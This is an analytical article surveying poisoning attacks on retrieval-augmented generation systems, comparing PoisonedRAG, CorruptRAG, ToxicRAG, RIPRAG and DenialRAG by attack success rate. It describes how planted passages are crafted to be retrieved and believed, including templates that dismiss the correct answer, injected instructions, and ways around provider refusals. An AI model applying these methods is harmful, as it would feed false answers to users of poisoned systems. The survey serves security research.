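# Does It Matter Which Language Model an Attacker Uses to Poison a RAG System?

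## How a RAG system is poisoned and which models take part

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write the answer. Developers use RAG because a language model on its own lacks information about events after its training, has gaps in specialised fields and sometimes generates made-up facts. A RAG system has three parts. The knowledge database is a collection of texts, for instance from Wikipedia, news sites or a company's own files. The retriever is a model that picks the texts closest to a question. The generator is the language model that writes the answer from those texts. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity are well-known applications of RAG.

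Anyone who can add a text to a RAG system's knowledge database can influence its answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) presented what they call the first attack of this kind. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants a few false texts that lead the system to give that answer. Outsiders can get texts into a database by editing Wikipedia pages, posting fake news or hosting a website that the operator collects, and an employee can add them to a private database from inside. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

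In most of the attacks below, a language model writes the false text, and this model often differs from the victim's generator. How much the difference matters depends on which steps of the attack involve each model.

### One question through the pipeline

The retriever has one encoder for questions and another for texts, although some retrievers use a single network for both. An encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system scores each text in the database by comparing its embedding with the question's, usually by dot product or cosine similarity, and keeps the *k* highest-scoring texts. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, *k* is 5 by default, and the three databases each hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The generator then receives the question, the *k* texts and a system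 prompt, which is the operator's standing instruction. In these experiments, the instruction is to give a short answer based on the texts, or to say that they don't contain one.

Zou and colleagues illustrate the attack with the question of who is chief executive of OpenAI. In the clean system, the retriever returns a text stating that Sam Altman has been chief executive since 2019, and the generator answers "Sam Altman". The attacker chooses this as the target question and "Tim Cook" as the target answer, then plants a short passage stating that Cook moved from Apple to OpenAI in 2024. When a user asks the question, the planted passage scores among the highest, so the retriever passes it to the generator, which answers "Tim Cook".

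The attacker has altered neither model, and users who ask about something else notice nothing. In the preprint of *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested the variant of the attack that uses no knowledge of the retriever by putting 1,000 unrelated questions to a poisoned system. Planted texts turned up for 0.3% of the questions and changed none of the answers.

Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns, whereas this attack plants a text in the database and requires access only to the corpus, as *TRIS* (2026) notes. A poison text contains a false statement of fact, whereas a prompt injection gives the model an instruction. Some attacks mix the two. HijackRAG, for example, which *One Shot Dominance* (2025) uses as a baseline, plants the question, a passage meant to divert the generator from its task, and an explicit order to print the target answer.

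### The attacker's objective and the two conditions

Suppose the attacker has *M* target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ with target answers $R_1, \dots, R_M$. Let $D$ be the clean database, $\Gamma$ the set of all poison texts, and $E(Q_i; D \cup \Gamma)$ the *k* texts that the retriever returns for $Q_i$ once the attacker has added $\Gamma$ to $D$. Zou and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,E(Q_i;D\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\}$$

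The term in the sum is 1 when the generator gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The expression is therefore the share of target questions on which the attack works, which researchers call the attack success rate (ASR). The attacker may plant $N$ texts for each question, so $\Gamma$ contains $M \times N$ texts.

An attacker who sees neither the database nor the generator cannot solve this problem directly, so Zou and colleagues derive from it two conditions that a single poison text *P* should meet. The retrieval condition requires the embedding of *P* to be close enough to that of the question for *P* to rank among the top *k*. *P* enters the formula only through the set $E$, so if it is not in that set, the generator never receives it and the answer is unaffected. Once *P* is in the set, the term becomes 1 only if the generator produces $R_i$. The generation condition therefore requires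 the generator to give the target answer when *P* is the only context. Zou and colleagues use this simplest case because the attacker does not know which other texts will be retrieved with *P*.

A comparison with cruder attacks shows that a poisoned text must both be retrieved and lead the model to the target answer. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in the Wikipedia database of Natural Questions, a public question set, and used Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. When each text was just the target question, the retriever returned all five, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 3%. Strings optimised to force the target answer out of a model never reached the top five, and the ASR was 2%. Readable false passages without the question in front made up 48% of the retrieved texts, and the ASR was 69%. Putting the question in front of the same passages raised these figures to 96%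 and 97%.

Zou and colleagues are guessing that a text that produces the target answer on its own will also do so alongside other texts, as they acknowledge when they call their solution heuristic. Success alone makes this more likely, but clean texts in the context make it less likely. The default experiment hardly tests this, because the five planted texts can fill all five places in the context. When Zou and colleagues let the retriever return 50 texts, so that about a tenth were poison, the ASR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, was 41%, compared with 99% when the retriever returned five.

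Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this a central objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they examined, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would outnumber the correct ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one text.

ASR also depends on how replies are scored, so a five-point gap between two papers may come from scoring alone. Zou and colleagues count a success when the target answer appears anywhere in the reply. When they checked this by reading the replies themselves, the ASR on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% with GPT-4 as the generator and rose from 97% to 98% with PaLM 2. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge the replies, by default the same DeepSeek model that writes their poison.

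The figures near 97% are for generators from 2023. In *RIPRAG*, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack against newer generators, with at most three planted texts per question and a reranker, a model that re-sorts the retriever's first selection. With three texts on Natural Questions, the ASR was 52% against Qwen3-8B and 39% against DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The number of texts, the retrieval and the generators all changed at once, so the drop does not measure how much harder newer generators are to mislead.

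### How the attacker writes the text

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question meets the retrieval condition perfectly but gives the generator no answer to repeat. Zou and colleagues therefore build each poison text by joining two pieces, one for each condition. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the target question itself as the retrieval piece, on the reasoning that no text resembles the question more closely. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead tune this piece with gradient methods.

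The piece that carries the falsehood comes out of a short loop:

1. The attacker gives a language model, the crafting model, the target question and the target answer, and asks for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer.
2. The attacker puts the target question to the crafting model with the new passage as its only context.
3. If the reply is the target answer, the attacker keeps the passage. If it is anything else, the attacker has the model write another, up to 50 times, and keeps the last attempt if none succeeds.

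In the main experiments, GPT-4 both wrote and checked the poisoned texts. Zou and colleagues report an average of 1.24 queries per text on HotpotQA, 1.62 on Natural Questions and 2.69 on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions. Each round takes one call to write and one to check, so an average below two presumably counts rounds, not calls. If so, at least three-quarters of the HotpotQA texts passed on the first attempt. In the preprint, they found high attack success rates even with a single attempt per text, and no further gain beyond ten.

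The attacker runs this loop without touching the victim's system. The crafting model writes the passage, then tests it by standing in for the victim's generator, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker assumes that a passage that misleads the crafting model will also mislead the generator. If the two are the same model, the test is closer to real conditions but still not identical, because the victim's generator receives the passage alongside other texts and under the operator's prompt. In the experiments, the randomness setting also differed, at 1 for crafting and 0.1 for the victim.

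Later attacks write the poisoned text differently but mostly keep the check. CorruptRAG has two versions. One fills a fixed template with the question, the correct answer and the target answer, marks the correct answer as out of date, and uses no language model. The other has a model rewrite the filled template as ordinary prose and then runs the check. Zhang and colleagues add the check because a safety-trained model may produce a rewrite that favours the correct answer.

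ToxicRAG uses the crafting model for even more steps. The model supplies the accepted answer, invents events that seem to have overturned it, names authorities that supposedly agree, and combines all this into one paragraph. It then answers the question from that paragraph and revises the paragraph if its reply does not contain the target answer. Lu and colleagues used a DeepSeek model for all of these steps, and the victims' generators were four small Llama and Qwen models, so the crafting model and the generator differed in every run. None of the loops in these three papers tests whether the text will reach the top *k*, which depends on the retriever, a second model that the attacker has to guess at.

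An attacker can also use a language model to propose the target answer. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 for this and checked by hand that each answer differed from the truth. ToxicRAG can also have a model propose the answer when the attacker doesn't specify one. An implausible false answer is presumably harder to plant than a plausible one, so a fair comparison of crafting models has to give them all the same target answers. Lu and colleagues make the same point about comparing attacks.

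### What the attacker may have access to

Published attacks draw on six kinds of access:

- *No language model.* The attacker writes the text by hand or fills in a template.
- *A model that writes text.* Any hosted or downloadable chat model will do for the loop above.
- *The weights and gradients of a substitute model.* The attacker can compute how a change of word shifts the output of a model under their own control, and tune the text accordingly.
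- *The same model as the victim's.* The attacker rents or downloads the very model that serves as the victim's generator.
- *Queries to the victim system.* The attacker puts questions to the running system and sees its answers, and so learns whether a planted text works.
- *Knowledge of the retriever.* This ranges from its name to its full parameters.

An attacker can have almost any of these without the others. The two most easily confused are having the same model as the victim and being able to query the victim's system. If an operator builds on a commercial model, an attacker can buy access to that model from the same provider and never send a request to the operator's system. *RAG Safety* (2025), which attacks systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph (a store of facts as linked entities), allows that its attacker may craft the poison with the victim's own language model, but still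 classes the attack as black-box because the attacker never observes the deployed system.

In RIPRAG, by contrast, the attacker does not know which generator the victim uses. The attacker plants texts, asks the target question, and trains a small language model using only whether the attack worked and how closely the text matches the question. The training takes hundreds to thousands of rounds, which Lv and colleagues concede could alert whoever monitors the system.

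The usual labels do little to distinguish these cases. "White-box" normally means that the attacker can see inside a component and "black-box" that the attacker cannot, but papers apply the words to different components and disagree on whether a black box may be queried. In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues use both labels for the retriever alone, and the attacker may not query the generator in either setting. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a paper on defences, uses the labels the same way, as does *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which calls the crafting model an "auxiliary LLM". The formal threat model in *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) instead defines a black-box adversary as one who can send queries to the system and observe the outputs, which PoisonedRAG rules out. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented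 Generation* (2026) likewise describes the attack MIRAGE as refining its texts under "black-box feedback".

*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), defines "white-box" and "black-box" separately for the retriever and the generator, and allows queries in both black-box cases. It uses "gray-box" for attackers with something in between, such as a surrogate retriever. It lists PoisonedRAG as a white-box attack, although one of PoisonedRAG's two variants needs no access to the retriever. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) counts access to the retriever's gradients as gray-box, whereas Zou and colleagues call it white-box. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) uses both terms for one attacker, who has full access to the retriever but none to the inside of the language model. That attacker does not know what users will ask and works from a sample of similar questions.

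The following attacks all carry the label "black-box" in their own papers, and in all of them the attacker lacks the retriever's parameters.

| Source | Crafting model | Queries to the victim system | Access to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Writes and checks; may or may not be the victim's model | None | Can add several texts per question, cannot read |
| Zhang and colleagues | None, or one that rewrites and checks | None while crafting; perhaps one beforehand to learn the correct answer | Can add one text per question, cannot read |
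| Lu and colleagues | Writes, checks and revises | None | Can add one text per question, cannot change existing ones |
| Lv and colleagues | A small model trained on the victim's responses | Hundreds to thousands | Can add texts repeatedly |
| *RAG Safety* | May be the victim's model | None | Can read and edit |

Lv and colleagues say that theirs is the only true black-box setting among those they discuss, and they criticise earlier work for relying on substitute retrievers. Yet their attacker receives feedback that Zou and colleagues' attacker does not, and the attacker in *RAG Safety* can read a database that neither of the other two can. Zhang and colleagues bar queries to the language model, but they also assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, and suggest asking the RAG system for it before the attack. For most factual questions, the attacker could use an encyclopedia instead.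 Lu and colleagues are more careful in their claim. They describe ToxicRAG as black-box towards the victim's components but not as knowledge-free, since it needs a model to write with and a model to test on.

An ASR labelled "black-box" may therefore come from an attacker who used no language model, any language model, or the victim's language model, or who was allowed a thousand practice attempts on the victim.

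### Two comparisons

Let $A(c,v)$ be the ASR when the attacker uses crafting model *c* and the victim's generator is *v*. Everything else is fixed: the questions, target answers, database, retriever, number of planted texts and *k*. $A(\varnothing,v)$ is the ASR when the attacker uses no language model.

The value of having a model is $A(c,v) - A(\varnothing,v)$. This difference depends on $v$, on how many texts the attacker may plant, and on what an attacker without a model does instead, such as writing the texts carefully by hand or using a one-line template.

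The value of having the right model is harder to isolate. One might compare $A(v,v)$ with $A(c,v)$, that is, poison from the victim's own model with poison from another. But *v* may simply write better false prose than *c*, and its text would then do better against any victim. One might instead keep the crafting model and compare $A(c,c)$ with $A(c,v)$. In that case *c* may simply be a generator that repeats false context more readily than *v* does, whoever wrote it. A rough model of the ASR separates these effects:

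$$A(c,v) = m + w_c + g_v + s\cdot\mathbf{1}\{c=v\}$$

Here *m* is an overall level, $w_c$ is how effective text from *c* is against generators in general, $g_v$ is how easily *v* is misled in general, and *s* is the extra success when the two are the same. The quantity *s* is the same-model advantage. For any two models *a* and *b*, each used once in each role, the other terms cancel:

$$s = \frac{A(a,a) + A(b,b) - A(a,b) - A(b,a)}{2}$$

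All four measurements are necessary to distinguish a same-model advantage from a difference in how easily the two models are misled. In an invented example, poison from *a* succeeds on 95% of questions against *a* and 80% against *b*, while poison from *b* succeeds on 90% against *a* and 75% against *b*. Model *a* is 15 points easier to mislead whichever model writes the text, so the formula gives an *s* of zero. The first two figures alone would suggest a same-model advantage of 15 points.

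Any advantage from matching the crafting model to the generator has to come through the generation condition, because the retriever is a separate model and the match does not raise a text's ranking. If the retriever returns a lone poison text for only half of the target questions, the ASR can hardly exceed 50%, and any advantage in generation has half the effect on the total.

Using the victim's own model could help an attacker meet the generation condition in two ways. The model might write in a way that it is especially responsive to, or the check might help by rejecting passages that fail on the victim's model. In PoisonedRAG, the check seems to have had a limited effect for HotpotQA. If at most a quarter of the passages there failed the first check, the check changed at most a quarter of the texts that the attacker planted.

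When poison from a different model already succeeds on 97% of questions in both directions, *s* cannot exceed three points, because no ASR can pass 100%. A small *s* is also hard to detect with few questions. Zou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues use 100 questions per dataset, and an ASR of 90% on that many questions has a standard error of three percentage points. An *s* calculated from four such figures has about the same error if they are treated as independent, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a true advantage of five points. Using the same questions in all four cells can reduce the error, since some questions are hard to poison for every pair of models.

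Zou and colleagues state that the crafting model may be the same as the victim's or a different one, and they tested both cases. They tested GPT-4's poison on eight generators, and poison from four other crafting models on PaLM 2. These tests fill one row and one column in the grid of crafting models against generators. The formula needs four cells for each pair of models, and every pair is missing at least one.

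## Whether the attacker needs a language model at all

Measuring a crafting model's contribution requires an attack that also works without the model. CorruptRAG comes close to a controlled test because Zhang and colleagues built two versions with the same content but different wording. The AS version uses a fixed two-sentence template that describes the correct answer as outdated. For the AK version, GPT-4o-mini rewrites that text in about 30 words, with up to five attempts to pass the check.

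Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three datasets, planted one text per question and had the retriever return five texts. They compared CorruptRAG with PoisonedRAG's model-written prose, cut to one text per question, and with a fixed injected instruction to give the target answer. GPT-4o-mini served as the generator and also judged the answers. The attack success rates were:

| Planted text | Does a model write it? | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
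|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AS | No | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Yes, from the AS text | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Injected instruction | No | 85% | 95% | 87% |
| PoisonedRAG | Yes | 69% | 83% | 69% |

Having a model rewrite the pattern changed the ASR by −2, −1 and +4 percentage points. With 100 questions, these differences are hard to distinguish from chance. The four-point increase was on MS-MARCO and came from retrieval, since the retriever returned the rewritten text for 99% of the questions and the filled pattern for 95%.

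Both texts that needed no model succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG's prose, and the filled pattern also did so on the three other OpenAI generators in the study. Better retrieval does not explain this, because on Natural Questions the retriever returned PoisonedRAG's text for 99% of the questions and the injected instruction for only 90%. Dividing each ASR by the retrieval rate gives a rough success rate for texts that the generator read: 99% for the filled pattern, 94% for the injected instruction and 70% for PoisonedRAG's prose.

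The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring method. When Zhang and colleagues scored the MS-MARCO answers by hand, the filled pattern led PoisonedRAG's prose by 19 points. Its lead was 23 points under the model judge and 31 under string matching.

Model-written prose succeeded more often than an injected instruction when Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question and used PaLM 2 as the generator. Its success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, compared with 62%, 93% and 71% for the instruction. Part of this difference comes from retrieval, since the prose made up 96% of the retrieved texts on Natural Questions and the instruction only 73%. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned nearly all of both, the success rates differed by only six points. The number of texts probably matters too, since a plain assertion is enough when five false passages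 fill the context.

PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini date from 2023 and 2024. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) repeated three of these attacks on newer generators, again with one text per question and five retrieved. Each cell in the table gives the ASR on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order.

| Generator | Injected instruction | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84 / 90 / 90% | 50 / 55 / 37% | 83 / 82 / 66% |
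| GPT-5.2 | 92 / 99 / 91% | 55 / 66 / 40% | 82 / 91 / 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 / 57 / 53% | 46 / 46 / 30% | 76 / 91 / 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 34 / 35 / 43% | 49 / 46 / 35% | 60 / 49 / 46% |

An attacker with no language model did best against GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. Against GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, the injected instruction was much less effective, and the rewritten CorruptRAG text did better. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not run the AS version, so their results don't show whether the rewriting helped or the filled pattern would have done equally well.

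In the experiments of Zhurekbay and colleagues, every generator used the same retriever, but the injected instruction's success rate on the HotpotQA questions was 99% with GPT-5.2 and 35% with DeepSeek-V4-flash. This difference limits a broader claim in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026). The paper describes a single planted text whose fixed instruction was meant to make a system answer "Yes" to any question. After tests on 11 models and 11 datasets, it concludes that nearly any model obeys such a text once the retriever has returned it.

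### Naming the correct answer

When the attacker plants one text and the retriever returns five, the generator also reads four others, some of which may support the correct answer. PoisonedRAG's text asserts the target answer without resolving that disagreement. CorruptRAG's text supplies a reason to discount the other four, and the reason works whether a person, a program or a language model writes it.

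Several of Zhang and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. They added five texts supporting the correct answer for each question and had the retriever return ten. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 69% to 14%, while the filled pattern's fell from 97% to 80%. Deleting any one of four key words from the pattern lowered its ASR by at most six points on the same dataset, so the effect does not depend on a particular word. Putting the sentence with the false claim before the one dismissing the correct answer lowered it by nine points.

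The comparison between CorruptRAG and PoisonedRAG is therefore confounded, because the attacks differ in what the text claims and what the attacker has to know, as well as in who writes the text. A CorruptRAG attacker must have the correct answer to dismiss it, whereas a PoisonedRAG attacker needs only the question and a false answer.

Zhurekbay and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the content. In their DenialRAG attack, a language model writes a passage of up to 100 words that asserts the target answer, names the correct one and explains why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong. They removed or changed one element at a time and measured the ASR on four generators: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. A model wrote the passages throughout, so differences between the variants come from the content.

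Averaged over the three datasets and four generators, the full passage succeeded on 75% of questions. A version that kept the story of a correction but did not name the correct answer succeeded on 67%, and a version that only asserted the target answer on 58%. The denial added about 17 points, and roughly half of that gain came from naming the correct answer. Reducing the explanation to a single sentence of denial lowered success by only about five points.

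A difference of 17 points would account for much of the 15 to 28 points by which CorruptRAG's filled-in template beat PoisonedRAG's prose, but the figures come from different generators, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. A more direct test would compare PoisonedRAG's prose with a hand-written sentence that only asserts the target answer. Zou et al., Zhang et al. and Zhurekbay et al. all used an injected instruction as their simple baseline instead.

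When the database holds a company's internal figures, an outsider may not know the correct answer. Such an attacker can still state a false claim or inject an instruction, but cannot use CorruptRAG's pattern as designed.

Zhurekbay and colleagues' repeat of the earlier attacks also shows how much the ASR can differ between laboratories. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator on Natural Questions, they measured 79% for CorruptRAG-AK and 49% for PoisonedRAG, 16 and 20 points below Zhang and colleagues' figures. The ASR for the injected instruction was almost the same, at 86% compared with Zhang and colleagues' 85%. Zhurekbay and colleagues scored by string matching and kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly, which may explain some of the drop. They also do not name the model that wrote their poisoned texts, and a different model could have changed the texts for CorruptRAG-AK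 and PoisonedRAG but not the injected instruction, which is fixed.

More elaborate writing does not appear to make much difference. Lu and colleagues compared ToxicRAG, which uses invented events and authorities, with four rival attacks, including CorruptRAG, which fills in a pattern. Across twelve pairings of dataset and generator, ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival ranged from zero to 11 points. The comparison did not equalise the length of the texts or the number of calls to the crafting model, so some of that lead may come from longer texts or extra calls.

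### Poison written by people

An attacker without a language model can also write freely instead of filling in a pattern. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) compared false passages written by people with ones generated by a model. They paid 104 crowd workers to alter about 2,000 Wikipedia passages so that each contradicted the original but still seemed realistic. They also built a generator on BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, which repeatedly blanks out a name or phrase in a passage and fills the gap with something else.

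Pan and colleagues compared human-written and machine-written false passages directly by giving question-answering models the true passage along with three false versions. A crowd worker wrote one, and the BART generator produced the other two by replacing names in one and grammatical phrases in the other. When a model answered wrongly, they recorded which false version the answer came from. The human-written versions misled the models no more often than the machine-written ones, although the workers made subtler changes, such as swapping "former" and "latter". Pan and colleagues suggest that most of the questions were so shallow that changing a name was enough to mislead the models.

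Neither the workers nor the generator knew the questions, which limits the test as evidence about targeted poison. A worker might change a detail irrelevant to the questions, while the name-replacing version changed every name it found, and most answers in this dataset were names. The result therefore partly reflects how often a false passage happened to change the answer, and the advantage of replacing every name disappears once the attacker knows the target question. The attacked models were also older ones that answer by copying a span of text, and they may respond to false prose differently from a current chat model.

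Knowing the question made a much larger difference than who or what wrote the passages, and an attacker can choose a question without a language model. With about 18,000 untargeted machine-written passages in the database, the strongest model's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 62% to 49%. With about 10,000 passages in which the generator had replaced the answers to the test questions, the rate fell to 30%.

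Whether a person or a language model wrote the poison may matter more when people check a database's contents. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) reports that human evaluators were mostly worse at spotting false text written by ChatGPT than human-written false text with the same meaning. Wikipedia editors or a company's document reviewers might therefore let more model-written poison through, which would increase the attacker's chance of getting a text into the database and keeping it there. Experiments on ASR don't measure that chance because the researchers insert the poison themselves.

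### What a crafting model adds

Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for adding a model to CorruptRAG. The filled pattern pairs an answer with one question, while the rewritten text states the falsehood as a full sentence, which a generator could also apply to related questions. In their example, a text claiming that we live in the 19th century should also affect the answer to a yes-or-no question about the century. However, they do not measure ASR for related questions.

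Their closest test used reworded versions of the same question. When a model paraphrased each question before retrieval, the ASR of the filled pattern fell by 6 points on Natural Questions, 3 on HotpotQA and 18 on MS-MARCO, while that of the rewritten text fell by 5, 1 and 17. Rewriting the text therefore made the attack barely more robust to paraphrased questions. The benefit could be larger for questions about a related fact, which are a harder case.

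A model also makes it easy to produce several different texts for one question. Zou and colleagues ran GPT-4 with enough randomness that the same request produced a new passage each time, and filtering out duplicate texts did not change their ASR. An attacker using one fixed pattern would get five identical texts for a question, and a defender could search for the wording repeated across many questions. On a small scale, the attacker could avoid this by writing more patterns by hand.

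Fluency has helped less against automatic checks than one might expect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detector that looked for explicit instructions cut the injected instruction's ASR to about 6% but left both versions of CorruptRAG above 90%. The filled pattern passed about as easily as the rewritten prose, although it reads less naturally.

The model has a clearer advantage over human writers in cost and speed. Pan and colleagues paid workers one dollar per passage, and each passage took five minutes on average. At that rate, the 500 texts in one of Zou and colleagues' experiments (five for each of 100 questions) would cost $500 and take about 42 hours. Those texts are about 30 words long, so a person might need less time. GPT-4 needed fewer than three queries per text on average, and an attacker can run many queries at once.

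A program can fill in a fixed pattern even more cheaply than a language model can. The attacker still has to find a correct answer and a plausible false one for each question, and a language model speeds this up. In the AS experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied both answers but did not write the poisoned text. An attacker could find the answers by hand for ten target questions, but a model would save a great deal of labour for ten thousand.

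### Refusals by model providers

With CorruptRAG's filled pattern, an attacker refused by every provider of hosted language models could still reach an ASR above 90% against GPT-4o-mini. This limits how much providers can reduce poisoning by having their models refuse to write false text. For attackers who want model-written prose, the effect of refusals depends on how often a model refuses and how much a refusal hinders them.

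Zou and colleagues' query counts give a rough upper limit on how often GPT-4 refused. If each query is one round of writing and checking, about a fifth of the attempts on HotpotQA failed for any reason, including refusal. On MS-MARCO more than three-fifths failed, but three or four questions on which all 50 attempts failed would be enough to raise the average count from 1 to 2.7.

Zhang and colleagues' check guards against a less visible form of resistance, rewrites that favour the correct answer, but these seem to have hindered their attacker little. With GPT-4o-mini as both writer and generator, the rewritten texts succeeded on 95% to 97% of questions, so very few of them can still have favoured the correct answer after at most five attempts.

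In 2026, Lu and colleagues used a hosted DeepSeek model to generate ToxicRAG's more blatant fabrications. If the model's reply contains no usable list of events or authorities, their program inserts stock sentences and generic institution names instead. A refusal at that step would make the text more repetitive but wouldn't stop the attack.

Attackers can also avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and running it themselves. Zou and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, whose poison reached 92% and 95% on Natural Questions after they gave the models two examples. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as victims on a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker would need little hardware to write poison with models of that size. In RIPRAG, the attacker trains a small model to write the poison.

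Most of the target questions in these experiments are about harmless facts, such as the number of episodes in a television season or the county a town is in. A request for a false passage about such facts looks like a request for fiction or test data, so a provider has little reason to refuse it. Hosted models may well refuse more often when the falsehood is about a medicine or an election. An attacker would then have to reword the request, switch to a downloaded model or write the two-sentence passage by hand.

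## Whether false prose written by one model misleads another

An attacker who does not know which generator the victim uses has to write the poison with some other model. This made little difference in the PoisonedRAG experiments. GPT-4's poison misled seven other generators about as often as it misled GPT-4, and it misled PaLM 2 as often as PaLM 2's own poison did. These models date from 2023, and the results do not rule out a same-model advantage of a few percentage points.

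### One writer, eight generators

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write the poison and tried it on RAG systems that differed only in the generator. Their results form one row of the grid $A(c,v)$, with GPT-4 as the crafting model *c* throughout. The attacker planted five texts per question, knew nothing about the retriever, and achieved these attack success rates:

| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Mean |
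|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% | 94.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 98% | 96% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 95% | 98% | 91% | 94.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 94% | 89% | 90.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 97% | 92% | 94.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 91% | 96% | 89% | 92.0% |

The mean is 94.0% for GPT-4 and 93.9% for the other seven generators. GPT-3.5, from the same developer as the crafting model, is slightly below both. Larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. In the Llama family, the smaller model gave the target answer more often, but in the Vicuna family, the smallest gave it least often.

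Despite this near-tie, there could still be a same-model advantage of a few points. GPT-4 may be harder to mislead than the other models, whichever model writes the poison, and that could hide the advantage.

Retrieval hardly affects the comparison on HotpotQA, because the retriever returned nearly all the planted texts and they filled the context. GPT-4 gave the target answer to 93% of these questions, the lowest rate among the eight models, even though it had written the passages and had been used to test each one. Evidently, a passage that passes this test can still fail against the same model.

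Scoring by hand shows no advantage either, with GPT-4 in the middle of the five models tested. When Zou and colleagues read the replies to the Natural Questions, they counted successes on 98% of questions for PaLM 2, 96% for Llama-2-7B, 92% for GPT-4, 87% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for Vicuna-7B.

The idea gets a little more support from the results where the attacker knew the retriever and tuned the retrieval piece of each text. In those tests, the attack's mean success rate was 96.3% against GPT-4 and 93.6% against the other seven models. Part of that gap comes from a single low result, 74% for Llama-2-13B on MS-MARCO, and the attack succeeded slightly more often against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4, with a mean of 97.0%.

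### Five writers, one generator

Zou and colleagues also varied the crafting model while keeping PaLM 2 as the generator, which gives one column of the grid. The table shows the ASR and, after the slash, the share of the five retrieved texts that were poison.

| Crafting model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 99 / 97% | 97 / 100% | 91 / 88% | 95.7% |
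| GPT-4 | 97 / 96% | 99 / 100% | 91 / 89% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 / 95% | 99 / 100% | 89 / 84% | 95.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95 / 95% | 98 / 100% | 90 / 82% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92 / 93% | 96 / 99% | 79 / 80% | 89.0% |

False text written by PaLM 2 itself had the same mean ASR as text written by GPT-4. However, GPT-4 worked from the instruction alone, while Zou and colleagues also gave the other four writers, including PaLM 2, two finished examples. The column therefore compares models that had somewhat different help, and the weaker ones might have done worse without the examples.

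Only Llama-2-7B did clearly worse, mostly on MS-MARCO. Some of the loss came from retrieval, since fewer of Llama's texts than GPT-4's reached PaLM 2. Retrieval doesn't explain all of it, because Vicuna's texts did only slightly better in retrieval but had an attack success rate (ASR) 11 percentage points higher. When the attacker tuned the retrieval piece, Llama's share of the retrieved texts rose from 80% to 89% and its ASR from 79% to 84%. The remaining gap is probably due to weaker passages.

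Llama-2-7B was thus the least effective writer and also, in the previous table, the generator that GPT-4's poison misled most often. Suppose an attacker knows that the victim runs Llama-2-7B. With no same-model advantage, the additive formula predicts a mean ASR of about 90% for Llama's own poison:

$$0.890 + 0.970 - 0.957 = 0.903$$

GPT-4's poison reached 97% against the same generator. Switching from GPT-4 to Llama would help the attacker only if matching the victim added more than about seven points.

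The row and the column together come close to a full test for one pair of models. For GPT-4 and PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues measured three of the four cells, and only PaLM 2's poison against GPT-4 is missing. If *x* is the mean ASR in that cell, the same-model advantage is

$$s = \frac{0.940 + 0.957 - 0.957 - x}{2} = \frac{0.940 - x}{2}$$

If PaLM 2's poison also succeeded on 94% of questions against GPT-4, *s* would be zero. An advantage of five points would require *x* to be 84%. Nothing in the other results suggests a drop that large, but only the missing test could rule it out.

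### Comparison with a text that no model wrote

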